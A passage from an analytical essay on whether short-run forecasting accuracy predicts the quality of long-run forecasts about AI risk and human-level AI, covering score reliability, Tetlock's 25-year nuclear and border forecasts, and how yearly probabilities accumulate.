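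A short-run score contains luck as well as skill, and luck weakens correlations. Let the score be the sum of the two. If luck has nothing to do with people's views on long-run risk, adding it leaves the covariance between scores and views unchanged but makes the scores vary more. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

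Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. When scores are unreliable, their observed correlation with estimates of long-run risk shrinks, which psychologists call attenuation. If the risk estimates are also unreliable, perhaps because people would answer differently next week, the correlation is further multiplied by the square root of their reliability.

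Suppose participants' true skill varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 on the Brier score, and luck on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.12. Over 38 independent questions, luck in the average score has a standard deviation of 0.12/√38 = 0.019. Reliability is then 0.51, and a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.21. If the questions are related and equivalent to only ten independent ones, reliability falls to 0.22 and the same correlation appears as 0.14.

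With 169 people, the 95% margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.15 in each direction. Correcting for a reliability of 0.22 widens it to about 0.32, so an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with anything from a modest negative relationship to a modest positive one. At that reliability, the researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.30 more than half the time.

The problem is worse because the organisers chose participants who were already good forecasters or specialists. These participants differed less in skill than the general public would, so luck accounts for more of the variation in their scores.

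Researchers can estimate the reliability from the tournament's data by splitting the 38 questions in half at random and correlating people's scores on the halves. If that correlation is r, a standard formula gives 2r/(1 + r) as the reliability of the full set. For example, a correlation of 0.12 implies a reliability of 0.21. The estimate would be too high if the same surge in AI helped the same people in both halves.

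Shared luck can also bias a correlation in one direction. People who expected rapid progress in 2022 did well on the four AI results, and they may also worry more about AI risk. If so, concern about AI would look like a sign of skill after a surge in progress and of poor judgment after a slowdown. Using all 38 questions dilutes this effect, but also dilutes any evidence from the AI questions about forecasters' knowledge of AI. Using only the AI questions would make the scores more relevant but less reliable.

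Even if one side is right, participants' views might also be unrelated to their general skill. The tournament gives no good reason to prefer the risk estimates of its most accurate forecasters, but it doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Very few studies have scored the same forecasters over both short and long periods. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) did so with predictions that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Specialists and generalists estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. The last 25-year questions settled in 2022.

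The researchers split the scores into Murphy's components, but the accuracy summary for the 2022 tournament does not. The table averages over the three time horizons.

| Topic and group | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| Nuclear status, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.076 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.128 |
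| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.128 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists had twice the resolution of the other forecasters and almost the same calibration error, so their advantage came almost entirely from knowing more. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less, even though the researchers had suspected that specialists might exaggerate the dangers they study. On borders, the specialists were no better than the other forecasters.

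Accuracy declined at longer horizons on both topics, about 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear status. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the fitted Brier score rose by about 0.10 for borders and 0.04 for nuclear status. This fits what Tetlock and colleagues had expected, that accuracy would last longer where experts had shown useful knowledge early on. It gives some support for trusting a short-run record on the same subject, though two topics are too few to establish a general rule.

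The nuclear result also rests on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The data count Pakistan and North Korea in both the 1988 and 1997 exercises, and the same nuclear test can settle questions at more than one time horizon. The reported significance test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The groups were small too, with four specialists among 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 among 34 in 1997.

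Tetlock and colleagues list other weaknesses, including hurried answers and a scale with steps of ten percentage points. About 65% of all forecasts were zero. To give forecasters a fair chance, they chose quantities that change slowly, with change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Their study shows that some 25-year forecasts can reflect knowledge. But nuclear programmes leave traces for years before a test, and it isn't clear that the arrival of human-level AI would give comparable warning.

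### From benchmark scores to human-level AI

The best argument for using a short-run record is that forecasting skill persists, as it did from year to year in the Good Judgment tournament. Tetlock's earlier research also supports this, since specialists struggled to forecast better in their own fields than experts from other fields did. If general habits matter more than subject knowledge, a good record should be useful even on an unfamiliar topic.

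But the evidence that skill persists comes from questions that settled within months or a few years. No one can yet check a forecast of human-level AI against its arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models, concludes that the field lacks the settled forecasts needed to assess calibration. If human-level AI fails to arrive by an earlier deadline, we still can't tell whether a forecast of 2035 or one of 2080 is more accurate.

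Long-run forecasts also depend on beliefs that benchmark questions don't test. Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to three issues: whether current methods can reach human-level ability, how quickly AI would then improve further, and how fast it would spread through the economy. A record of forecasting MATH and MMLU scores is relevant to the first, because it shows how well someone anticipated the gains from larger models and better training. It is almost no evidence about whether AI systems will speed up AI research, or how long companies and governments will take to adopt them, so two people with identical benchmark forecasts could disagree by decades about when AI will do most human work.

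The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the forecaster's knowledge does. In a survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Since the previous survey, the first date had moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. Different wordings of the same definition can shift answers by another 10 to 15 years. A correction learned from precisely defined benchmark scores can't remove errors caused by wording.

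Sarma and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods, have all moved towards earlier dates. But survey respondents and market traders see the same new AI systems and often read the same models of computing power, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

Extending a short-run forecast also requires an assumption about how the yearly chance will change. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for a constant chance f over T years,

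total probability = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ,

under which a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war adds up to 63% over a century. They note that people often get this wrong, usually by underestimating how quickly risk accumulates. Short-run questions rarely test this skill, so a forecaster with an excellent record may still give inconsistent long-run probabilities.

In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If the yearly chance stayed constant from late 2022, the probability by 2100 would be about 9% using the superforecasters' figure and 60% using the experts'. But the yearly chance is unlikely to stay constant, and the long-run forecast depends heavily on how it changes. It would rise if AI began to automate its own development and fall if current methods stopped improving, and we can't tell from the 38 settled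 questions which will happen.

A reader can still give the short-run record some weight. Someone who trusted both groups equally would put the chance of AGI by 2030, as this question defines it, at 5%. If the four AI results favour the experts by 4 to 1 and fully carry over to AGI, the weighted average rises to 7.4%. At 65 to 1, it rises to 8.9%. If the reader sees only an even chance that success on benchmarks carries over to AGI, the lower ratio gives 6.2%. That doubt changes the average nearly as much as the choice between the two ratios does.

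The 2030 question will be a lopsided test. A "yes" will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought "no" was very likely. We would learn much more about whose view of AI to trust from questions that settle in different years and on which the groups give different probabilities near 50%.
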